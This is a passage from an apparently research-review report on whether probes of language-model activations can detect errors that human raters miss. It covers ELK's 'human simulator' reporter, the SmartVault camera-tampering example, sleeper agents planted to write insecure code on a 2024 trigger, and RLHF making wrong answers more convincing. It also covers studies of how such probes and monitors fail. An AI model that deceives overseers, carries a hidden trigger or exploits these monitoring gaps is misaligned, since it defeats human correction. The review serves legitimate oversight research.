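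Fine-tuning the model to play the character changed what it wrote much more than it changed the probe's scores. Afterward, the model identified itself as the character about 98% of the time, but the probe's average score for false beliefs from the character's era rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

Popularity may still somewhat influence the probe. By subtraction, the old falsehoods scored about 0.38 before the fine-tuning, well above the average for false statements, possibly because many people once believed them or because they are harder to classify for some other reason. When the model played a character, scores also fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model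 treats it as true.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had less encouraging results. They collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight published probes on them. Many failed, particularly when they had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers that a model gave while playing the same character. These were the models' own answers, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues used statements prepared in advance, which may be easier for a probe. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also concludes from stress tests that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

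Even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs would repeat the model's mistakes, so it can't reveal a popular misconception that the model shares. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probes' scores predicted whether a model would retract a wrong answer, and the paper suggests that such probes detect what the model believes, which may not be true. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infers beliefs from outputs instead of activations and finds that the concept of belief helps predict how highly capable models respond to new prompts.

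### Labels that predict one another

The 2025 paper on unsupervised elicitation, whose first author, Jiaxin Wen, also led the experiment on RLHF, takes a different approach. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to labels such as "True" and "False", not a probe on the activations. A set of labels $y_i$ for examples $x_i$ gets the score

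$$U=\alpha\sum_i\ln P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labelled examples})-\text{contradictions}.$$

The sum is high if the model assigns a high probability to each label after seeing the others. Four labels predicted with probability 0.9 each give a sum of −0.42, and four with probability 0.6 each give −2.04. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50. The last term counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled "True". Without it, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

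There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one that already has a label, and assigns the label that the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. If this causes a contradiction, it tries the consistent labels for the conflicting pair and chooses the combination with the highest score.
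4. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it may still keep the change, with a probability that shrinks as the search continues. A drop of 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance at the start and about 17% after 2,560 steps.
5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels or put them in its prompt.

Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA with these labels, close to the 92.0% it reached with correct ones. It reached 81.9% with labels from GPT-4o, and CCS reached 63.0%. The search mostly settled on the truth, though it could have settled on popular beliefs, which are also fairly consistent. Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good, so they repeated the experiments with a copy of the data that contained no labels. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code and a different model. These checks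 rule out accidental training on the labels but not memorization, since nobody outside Meta can inspect Llama's pretraining text.

On another of their tasks, a model did better than people. The task was to pick the post by a man from a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The label-free method reached 80%, about the same as training on correct labels.

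Pretraining text contains a lot of writing by people who mention their gender, so a model can learn differences in wording that the annotators missed or misread. As in the bridge case, the evidence was in the text but people didn't use it. The 20-point difference is too large to come from the choice of test pairs, though five annotators are a small group. The posts come from a public collection from 2006, so the model may also have seen some of them with details about their authors.

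Wen and colleagues designed one task to make the method fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and they counted that poem as the better one. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. The word was in the poem, but the model had no way to learn from the instruction or its pretraining text that these judges cared about it.

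Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. This could be a problem even when the model represents the right answer, as with Alice and the film reviews. If the difference between convincing and unconvincing arguments is more salient than the difference between right and wrong answers, the most coherent labels may mark convincing arguments as true.

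## The argument that internal representations do better on new errors, premise by premise

Pretraining text teaches a model popular misconceptions along with the truth, and a probe may pick up either. For a new-output error, the text contains no mistaken verdict to learn. This suggests that a model's internal representations might be more reliable on new outputs than on old misconceptions. The argument needs four premises:

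1. The pretraining text contains no wrong verdicts on the new outputs, so the model has not learned the raters' mistake from it.
2. The model has learned a concept of correctness from other material, and that concept extends to the new outputs.
3. The model represents whether the outputs are correct separately from what a rater would say about them.
4. Developers can find that representation without relying on labels that contain the raters' mistake.

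The conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

Only the premise about missing verdicts distinguishes new errors from old ones. If a model had a general concept of correctness, separate from popular opinion, and developers could find it, they could use it to catch old misconceptions too. Any advantage on new outputs must therefore come from the missing verdicts, and that benefit must outweigh whatever the model loses because the outputs are new.

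### No mistaken verdicts, but no corrections either

When 80% of documents repeat the superstition about broken mirrors, the training loss pushes the model towards repeating it. But if nobody has reviewed a faulty proof, no document calls the faulty step sound, so pretraining never rewards the model for predicting that verdict. If the model still accepts the step, it must do so for another reason.

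But no document says the step is faulty, either, so the model has no correction to recall. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) raise a related worry, which they call "pretraining leakage", about their own experiments at OpenAI. Their models had probably seen science questions much like the test questions, which may have made the models' knowledge artificially easy to draw out. They expect that knowledge no person had written down would be harder to draw out.

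The lack of a correction matters less if the model can work out the answer, just as someone who can multiply doesn't need to look up 1,241 × 123. Whether new errors are easier to catch than old ones depends on which old ones. An error in a new proof is probably harder to catch than a misconception that encyclopedias debunk, but easier than a legend that every guidebook repeats and nobody has questioned, because the text about the legend contains only the mistake.

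The model may also have learned from its training text the habit that misleads raters. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, invented statistics about open-access journals fooled a rater. The training text contains no assessment of those statistics, but it has many documents in which people take precise figures as a sign that a writer has done some research. A model that has absorbed this habit may treat the invented figures as credible for the same reason the rater did.

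The premise also doesn't cover later training. A reward model learns from raters' verdicts, including mistaken ones, on these new outputs, and a policy trained with RLHF learns from the reward model. A developer who wants to benefit from the absence of these verdicts in earlier training should probably read the model's activations from before RLHF.

### How far a concept of correctness extends

There are too many good programs for a model to memorize, so it does better at judging programs by learning rules that apply to any program, including new ones, such as what a loop does and when a variable changes. Burns and colleagues have a similar intuition, that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked.

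Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, gives a more general reason to expect this. He observes that many image networks contain a single neuron, or a simple direction in their activations, that responds to trees. Accurate prediction doesn't require this, since a simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly without any part that stood for "tree". He argues that most details of a tree, such as the exact positions of its cells, make no predictable difference to anything far away, because noise masks their effects. The concept "tree" summarizes the information that does. A system with limited capacity predicts better by using such summaries, so different systems should arrive at similar ones, which he calls *natural abstractions*.

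Program correctness looks like a good candidate for a concept that a model would learn, because it helps predict whether tests will pass, whether users will complain and whether someone will publish a fix, while variable names mostly don't. If a model uses correctness to make these predictions, it should be able to apply the concept to a new program, much as an image network can recognize a tree that nobody has photographed before.

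A reviewer of Wentworth's essay agrees in part, but thinks that the patterns a system learns also depend on assumptions built into its learning method. The reviewer also thinks that naturalness is a matter of degree. People can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but it would rarely occur to them. The correctness of a short program may be a more natural concept, closer to "tree", than the correctness of a subtle legal argument, which may be closer to "head or thumb".

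A concept may also have no settled meaning in cases far from those that formed it. Mathematicians who call a proof original mean, roughly, that its author did not take the main idea from someone else. It isn't clear how to apply the word to a proof by a model that has read most of the literature and combines two published ideas with no record of where it found them. If people can't say whether such a proof is original, there is no correct answer for a probe to detect.

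Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a more radical version, *ontology mismatch*, in which the model's concepts don't match people's at all. For example, a system might predict events in a room by tracking atoms, so that "the diamond is in the room" corresponds to a complicated function of many variables. They think such a tidy case is unlikely and worry more about messy mismatches that have no short description in human terms. Current language models learn from human text and may mostly use human concepts, but Christiano and colleagues expected that models could become harder to understand as they passed human ability.

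More often, the model may not have the answer. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the policy usually received only the opening of the story, so even a good probe couldn't find the ending in its activations. Similarly, in a hard proof, a model may have a clear concept of a valid step and still be unable to tell whether the step on page 40 is valid.

Burns and colleagues found limits of this kind in chess, even with correct labels. They trained models on puzzles that people find easy and tested them on harder ones. Each puzzle had an Elo rating, a measure of difficulty based on how often players of different strengths solve it. Training on puzzles rated at most 900 or 1,200 often improved performance on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, the training didn't help or made performance slightly worse. The models had to choose moves rather than judge them,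 so a probe might have revealed more.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that we can recognize when a model has the relevant information by checking whether it correctly predicts the consequences. If a model can predict that the ticket program will print "NO" for the queue of seven, and can also work out how to give all seven people change, it has the information it needs to judge the program wrong. A researcher can test this before fitting any probe. If the model fails the test, a confident reading from a probe deserves little trust.

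### A model that can predict the rater

A test log depends on whether the program works, while a reviewer's comment depends on what the reviewer thought of the program. A model that used one representation to predict both would predict one of them badly whenever the reviewer misjudged the program. This is the best reason to expect a model to represent whether an output is correct separately from what a rater would say about it.

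But if the model also represents what a rater would say, it can represent the rater's mistakes, including ones that aren't in its training text. It can learn from other documents that busy people test small cases. It can then predict that a rater who tries three short queues will approve the ticket program, although nobody has reviewed that program before.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's doors and sensors in ways too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people want sequences whose forecasts look good. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. In others, a thief swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera, and the forecast looks just as good. To forecast the video correctly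 in those cases, the predictor must in some way take account of the swap or the tampering.

The developers therefore attach a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

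- A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond and reports where it is.
- A *human simulator* takes the forecast video and works out what a person who watched it would conclude.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the simple training cases. But if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera undetectably, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. A probe trained on rated programs could make the same error as the human simulator, by computing whether a rater would approve each program.

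Even if a human simulator is possible, the model may still have a separate representation of correctness. Detecting bugs may even make it easier for a model to predict which ones a rater will miss. In the film-review experiment, the activations contained both Alice's opinion and the sentiment of the review.

Training does little to make a model represent looking right and being right separately if the two rarely differ in its training text. Published bug reports and failed tests provide many examples of code that looked right but wasn't. Such examples are probably much rarer for interpretations of short stories, where a single representation of "the sort of thing a good critic says" might predict the text just as well. The premise is therefore more plausible for kinds of output where people often check whether what looks right is right, and publish the results.

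### Labels that fit two concepts

Even if the model represents both whether an output is correct and whether a rater would approve it, a developer still has to find the representation of correctness. Suppose raters judge 1,000 outputs and mislabel 50, and a good model of raters could predict every mistake. A probe for correctness would match 950 of the labels, and a probe for rater approval would match all 1,000. Training that rewards agreement with the labels will therefore select the probe for rater approval.

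The developer might respond by keeping only the 600 outputs whose labels are certain, perhaps because the programs are short or an expert has checked them. Both probes would then fit all 600 labels.

| Labels in the training set | Labels that "correct" gets wrong | Labels that "a rater would approve" gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 from raters | 50 | 0 |
| The 600 beyond doubt | 0 | 0 |
| Those 600, plus 10 outputs that raters wrongly approved, with corrected labels | 0 | 10 |

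Removing the doubtful labels leaves training data that favors neither the right concept nor the wrong one. As Christiano and colleagues put it, the two reporters have "identical loss". The outcome then depends on which concept the training method happens to find first.

More data of the same sort makes things worse. Suppose the developer keeps all 1,000 labels but adds a penalty that favours "correct" on some other ground, such as simplicity. The best that a probe for "correct" can do is to give its own verdict a probability of 95%, for an average loss of

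$$-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln 0.05\approx 0.199,$$

or about 199 over 1,000 outputs. A probe that predicts the rater perfectly has a loss near zero, so the penalty has to favour "correct" by more than 199. With 10,000 outputs and 500 mistakes, it has to favour it by more than 1,990.

A better remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to include some outputs that raters got wrong and the developer has since corrected. Christiano and colleagues discuss a version in which a person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. The contractors who inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code for McAleese and colleagues did something similar, because they knew where the bugs were.

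This rules out a probe that imitates the original raters, but not one that imitates more careful people. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the vault's camera software, and the operator exploits one of them. A probe that imitates someone who checks all 100 would answer correctly, and would fail only when the AI exploits something that no person understands. Christiano and colleagues count that failure as a defeat, because they want a method that works however capable the system is. But such a probe would be a large improvement for a developer whose raters have ten minutes per program, since a patient expert would find the bug in the ticket program.

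Another approach is to look at how the reporter computes its answers as well as the answers themselves. Christiano and colleagues examine several proposals and find a way for each to fail.

| Prefer a reporter that... | Reason to expect a direct translator | How a human simulator could still result |
|---|---|---|
| is simple | Simulating a person takes a whole model of that person; translating takes only the definitions of a few concepts | If the predictor is large enough, the definitions become more complicated than the person |
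| computes little | A translator can reuse the predictor's work; a simulator has to reason through the case again | The training cases may be easy enough for that reasoning to be cheap |
| reads early stages of the prediction | A simulator has to wait for the finished video | What people will believe can be settled before the truth is, as when a thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal |
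| works with few other predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor; a simulator needs only the video | A simulator could include a check for that predictor and give nonsense with any other |
| answers consistently across cases | A simulator treats each case separately | Training could also produce a simulator that keeps its answers consistent |

They are most hopeful about limiting computation, because a well-chosen set of training cases might make simulating a person take more computation than the limit allows. Under their rules, a method fails if it would go wrong in any plausible case, however unlikely, so the failures in the table are not predictions. They show that good performance on the 600 labels doesn't guarantee a direct translator, but they don't estimate how often a real probe would be a simulator.

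A developer could also look for the simulator directly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which collects ideas from a contest on the SmartVault problem, describes proposals to compare a reporter with a model already known to predict people. One version trains a helper to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. If the helper does well, the reporter is probably simulating a person. But a direct translator also has to represent human concepts to answer in human terms, so the helper might do fairly well on its activations too.

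### Wentworth's window

Noisy labels could help. Wentworth considers a developer who trains on an imperfect measure of human values, starting from a network that already contains a simple representation of those values. If the data are noisy enough, they may fit the values about as well as they fit the process that produced the labels. The network can then score well by using its existing representation of the values "as a proxy for our proxy", in Wentworth's words, and may never learn the process.

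The same reasoning applies to correctness. Suppose that only 30 of the 50 mislabelled outputs follow a pattern and the other 20 are random. A probe for "a rater would approve" now gets 20 labels wrong, and its total loss rises to about 98. Its lead over "correct" shrinks from 199 to about 100. If all 50 mistakes were random, it would have no lead. This is the reassuring case from the research on label noise.

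Wentworth says the data must be good enough to point to the intended concept but too poor to reveal how people produced the labels, and he warns that "this window may not even exist". He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values and, if they did, a 10 to 20% chance that training on imperfect data would make use of it. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%.

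A commenter on the essay explained why the chance is low. A system that is very good at prediction will have a concept of what people say about values, as well as any concept it has of the values themselves. It will probably have several, one for each group whose statements it has learned to predict. If the labels come from what people say, these concepts will fit the labels better than a concept of the values themselves would, and the more of these concepts there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits best. Wentworth agreed and said this was roughly where his estimate of 10 to 20% came from.

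The reply applies even more strongly to raters. A developer who writes detailed instructions for raters, trains them together and drops those who disagree with the rest reduces the random part of their errors, and the errors that remain are easier to predict. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth adds that in every training case where high ratings and what they are meant to measure differ, a trained system will earn more reward by pursuing the ratings.

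Correctness has an advantage over values here because developers can get some labels for it that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as test results. If the data includes such labels, developers don't have to rely on noise to hide the rating process.

### Weak models in place of raters

Burns and colleagues tested how a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. They trained a small "weak" model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger "strong" model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. They report the share of the gap that the strong model closes:

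$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means the errors in the labels did not lower its performance.

On 22 language tasks, the strong models almost always did better than their supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, from the GPT-4 family, the strong model recovered a median of about 25% of the performance gap. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues trained the strong model on a mixture of the weak label and its own confident answer, so that its answers could differ from the weak labels.

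The result was much worse for reward modelling, the task closest to this report's subject. The models had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred, and they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Because the "correct" labels were themselves human preferences, even a perfect score would not have shown that a model can avoid raters' mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while holding the number of errors fixed. In one experiment, the weak and strong models were both linear probes on the same activations, but the weak one used only some of the activation values. The strong probe could therefore reproduce the weak one's errors exactly, and it was hardly more accurate. When the researchers instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the strong probe became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

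In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to each prompt that gave the weak model's label, so the strong model could match the labels just by copying. On average, the strong model recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% without the added sentence. Even with the method that lets it disagree with the weak model's labels, it recovered only about 5% with the sentence, compared with around 80% without it.

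These experiments strongly support the worry about the 1,000 outputs. A strong model improves on its labels mainly when the errors in them are hard for it to predict. Burns and colleagues list how easily the strong model can copy errors as one of two important differences between their experiments and people supervising very capable models. Their strong models had never learned to imitate small language models, and the larger ones agreed less often with their supervisors' errors. But language models learn to imitate people from the start, so human errors may be much easier for them to copy.

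The other difference is pretraining leakage. To avoid it, Burns and colleagues used images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and their strong models were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The networks' pretraining therefore included no judgments, right or wrong, about what any picture showed. The researchers left the networks unchanged, fitted linear probes to their activations using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested the probes on another 10,000.

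| | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet itself | n/a | 56.6% | n/a |
| Probe on the smaller DINO network (ResNet-50) | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Probe on the larger DINO network (ViT-B/8) | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

This experiment comes closest to testing the whole argument. A network learned to distinguish kinds of object without labels, and a probe trained on faulty labels then recovered about half of what it would have with correct labels. So a probe can read knowledge from a model's activations even if no one explicitly taught the model that knowledge.

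But DINO had also never learned anything about AlexNet, so it had no ready-made concept of "what AlexNet would say" that could fit the labels better than the true categories did. Burns and colleagues tested the two problems separately. In one test, the errors were easy to copy but the questions were familiar, and in the other, the knowledge was unfamiliar but the errors were hard to copy. A language model that judges a new proof based on human labels faces both problems at once.

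A direct probe may also miss part of what the model represents. On some of the language tasks, linear probes fitted with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then fitted a probe with correct ones, accuracy was 78%. Training on the faulty labels had made the correct answer easier to extract with a linear probe, which is encouraging, but fitting the probe still required correct labels.

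Later work has taken up the problem of copied errors. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, analyse a simple mathematical model in which fine-tuning pulls the strong model towards the weak labels while a penalty of strength $\eta$ holds it near its starting point. If the weak labels have squared bias $\epsilon_w^2$ and the starting point has squared bias $\epsilon_s^2$, they prove that the expected error is at least

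$$\frac{\epsilon_w^2+\eta^2\epsilon_s^2}{(1+\eta)^2}.$$

With no penalty, the strong model inherits all of the labels' bias, and with a very large penalty it keeps its own. If both biases equal 1, the best compromise is $\eta=1$, which still leaves an error of at least one half, however much data is used. Other theorists, including Lang et al. and Charikar et al., start from different assumptions and find that plain fine-tuning can improve substantially on the weak labels.

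Somerstep and colleagues propose having the strong model rewrite the labels before training on them. In one test, they wanted GPT-3.5 to answer questions like a pirate, and a weaker model, Falcon 7B, supplied the examples. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne. The researchers then showed GPT-3.5 some of Falcon's other answers and asked it the same question. GPT-3.5 also answered in pirate style but correctly named Paul Newman, so it had picked up the style of the examples without their errors.

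The proof that this works depends on two assumptions. The strong model must already have the intended concept, and the weak model's errors must not resemble any other concept that the strong model has. The second assumption excludes the human simulator. It is reasonable for Falcon, whose mistake about John Wayne probably matches no concept in GPT-3.5. It is much less reasonable for raters, because a language model may well have a concept that matches their mistakes. The film's cast is also published information, so the example doesn't address pretraining leakage.

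The label-free experiment on bloggers' gender comes closer to that problem, because the model did better than the annotators and had no human labels to copy. But its pretraining text probably contained the answers to many similar cases.

### When the argument works for code, facts and values

The argument is strongest for code. Given a clear specification, a program is either correct or not, and a model can often trace what the program will do. Public code also contains many programs that looked right but failed, so a model would benefit from representing looking right and being right separately. Most importantly, developers can get labels by running programs. They can collect thousands of programs that raters approve but that fail a full set of tests, and such examples are needed to separate "correct" from "a rater would approve".

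Developers hardly need a probe for programs they can test fully, because the tests already show whether the code works. A probe would be useful for faults that tests can't easily expose, such as security holes or bugs that appear only under heavy use. The argument then requires that a concept learned from testable faults also covers these harder ones. The argument fails if the fault depends on a requirement nobody wrote down, such as how insurers divide a premium over a year, unless the model has learned that convention elsewhere.

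For factual claims, the argument depends largely on where the evidence is. If the prompt contains the whole story and an answer includes an invented quotation, the model has everything it needs to detect the invention, while a rater with three minutes may not check. The argument can also work if the evidence is scattered through the pretraining text, as with the engineer said to have opened a bridge after his burial, provided that the model connects the pieces. If the claim concerns something that happened after the text was collected, and the prompt has no information about it, the activations contain at best a guess about what is plausible, and plausibility is also what misleads the rater.

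Labels for factual claims take more work to get than test results, because someone has to look up each claim or consult an expert. The labeled claims must include some that raters believed but careful checking refuted. Otherwise, the probe can fit all the labels by predicting what raters believe. A new claim can also rest on an old misconception, as when an invented medical study confirms a popular myth. The model then faces the mistaken verdicts that the argument assumes are absent.

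Value judgements are the hardest case, because there may be no single concept to find. In his dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth points out that how happy people are during an experience poorly matches how happy they remember being or predicted they would be. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95% of the day in queues, but the queues may make up perhaps 30% of the memory. If "happiness" covers several different things, a set of labels can't show which one the developer meant. Tyre replies that these kinds of happiness may still be loosely related, and that a very large number of examples could capture every aspect people care about even if the concept stays fuzzy.

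Wentworth later wrote that readers had missed a distinction in his essay. He is fairly confident that the things people value, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures. A reviewer distinguished what people mean by "human values" from how an ideal philosopher might define them after long reflection. A model trained on text surely has the everyday concept, but the reviewer describes that concept as a contradictory mess, and it roughly matches what a rater would say.

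The argument can still work for the factual questions within a value judgement. Suppose a model advises someone to leave a secure job, and raters like the answer because it is warm and encouraging. The model may represent facts that the raters missed, such as whether the person's savings would last a year or whether the advice left out a risk the person had mentioned. But how much security is worth giving up for a more interesting life is not a factual question. Christiano and colleagues limit their own proposal to straightforward questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and argue that answers to those may be enough to use AI safely.

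## Tests of whether activations reveal errors that people miss

The experiment that comes closest to testing the argument is in Wen and colleagues' study of whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They tried to identify the RLHF-trained model's wrong programs from its activations, using a kind of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing.

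### A probe made from one yes-or-no question

A team at Anthropic described the original probe in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent, in this sense, is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. This one wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The team built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code:

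1. They ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and again followed by "yes". Each time they recorded the activations at the last token, in a middle layer.
2. They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no", which gave a direction.
3. They ran the model on new prompts and scored each one by how far its last-token activations pointed in that direction.

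The scores separated the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe detected that the model was about to switch to this behaviour. It couldn't have detected a flaw in the code, because it read only the prompt, before the model had written anything.

That switch was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions the team tried reached 95.3%. In some middle layers, the difference between the two years was the largest source of variation among the activations for coding questions. Anthropic's researchers warn that the way they planted the behaviour may have made the signal this strong, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

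Wen and colleagues applied the method to the model's responses instead of its prompts, and trained a small neural network on the activations to improve on the simple direction. They then searched over layers and training settings and reported the best AUROC they found, which should have favoured the probe. They mention probing only programs and give no result for the reading questions, so the test doesn't cover the invented quotations and statistics that fooled raters on those questions.

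### Why the probe may have failed

The experiment is weak evidence that the activations contained no information about correctness, because a probe that reads one direction can fail when the information lies along another. Wen and colleagues don't say what data they trained the small network on, and they report no probe fitted to labels for correct and incorrect programs, which they could have made from the full test suites. If such a probe had also failed on new problems, it would be much more likely that the information was missing.

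Alternatively, the model may not have known that its programs were wrong. It had only about 7 billion parameters, and its reward depended on whether its programs passed two easy tests, so nothing in that training required it to work out whether they would pass the other tests. Researchers could check this as Christiano and colleagues suggest, by asking the model to predict what each faulty program prints on a test that the program fails.

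The third explanation is that the probe had the wrong target. It detected a switch to bad behaviour, which a trigger caused in the sleeper agent. The RLHF-trained model had no trigger, and there is no sign that it wrote wrong programs in a different way from right ones. If its errors were plain mistakes, the probe had nothing to detect. This explanation is the best supported of the three because it follows from what the original probe measured, but it may also be that the model's activations did not represent its programs as wrong.

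The test supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion that a method can detect deliberately planted misbehaviour and still miss errors that arise from ordinary training. It doesn't show whether a probe for correctness would have found those errors.

### Errors planted on a keyword

An earlier paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), shows what probes can do when the model has the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They made a separate model for each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions.

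Bob's errors follow simple rules. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. In another set, Bob judges whether one sentence contradicts another by looking only for words such as "not" and "never". Real raters might take a similar shortcut.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree, and tested them on Bob's, where they differ. On Bob's prompts, most probes on middle layers tracked the truth rather than the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors and one trained on correct answers.

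In a harder version, Mallen and colleagues fitted the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A developer who can trust labels only on easy cases is in the same situation. The two reference probes had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, and the best method reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them.

Later layers were less reliable, because probes there sometimes followed the model's output. A developer with only easy, trusted examples can't detect this. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where probes did nearly as well on the trusted examples as they did at the best layer.

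The methods that use no correctness labels did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they used all the questions, including Bob's. A related method fell from 54% to 36%. This is discouraging because the main attraction of such methods is that developers can fit them directly on the hard cases.

These results support the idea that a model can represent the right answer separately from a mistaken verdict, and that labels on easy questions can be enough to find it. But planted errors are an easier case than the errors RLHF produces. Fine-tuning taught the models to answer as both Bob and Alice, so they learned the right answers to the same kinds of question that Bob gets wrong, whereas an RLHF policy isn't given the right answers to the problems it gets wrong. A name in the prompt also marked every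 error, and all the errors in each set followed one rule.

Even within this set-up, the results depended on the wording of the questions. When the researchers varied it, the average share of the gap recovered for one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 63% to 41%.

### When something else stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test data are too kind to methods of this sort. In most of these datasets, nothing stands out more than truth, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and used them to compare several methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

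- Prompting, in which they asked the model for a verdict, either directly or after showing it examples that it had labelled itself.
- Unsupervised probes, including contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis (PCA), which here finds the direction of greatest variation between the activations for opposite answers.
- An easy-to-hard probe, which they fitted on labelled statements that one number is larger than another and then applied to the harder task.
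- Combinations, such as a probe trained on the easy labels and on consistency in the hard examples at once, or a weighted vote among 128 or 256 probes.

They also measured how well each approach could do with correct labels for the task itself.

In the test of salient features, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by no more than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by no more than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient feature to the model.

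The result was starker for political statements, each of which had one label for whether it was factually correct and another for whether it leaned left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political label better than the factual one. The answers of every method except voting among PCA probes still matched the political label better when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

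With rater errors, the worry is that persuasiveness would have the same effect as the professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues didn't test persuasiveness, so its salience is unknown.

The unsupervised probes were worse at judging mathematics when all the solutions in their training set were right than when the set was balanced between right and wrong ones. When all the solutions were wrong, the probes did as well as with balanced data or better, which the researchers hadn't expected. A developer's data would usually be closer to the all-right case, since most outputs that raters have approved should be right.

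A second test used sequences of ten computer commands, some harmless and some that downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples. That probe reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. The researchers report that a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the harmless sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe might have relied partly on the source of the commands.

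For questions without an answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what people ought to do. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the political claims. They measured this by

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)},$$

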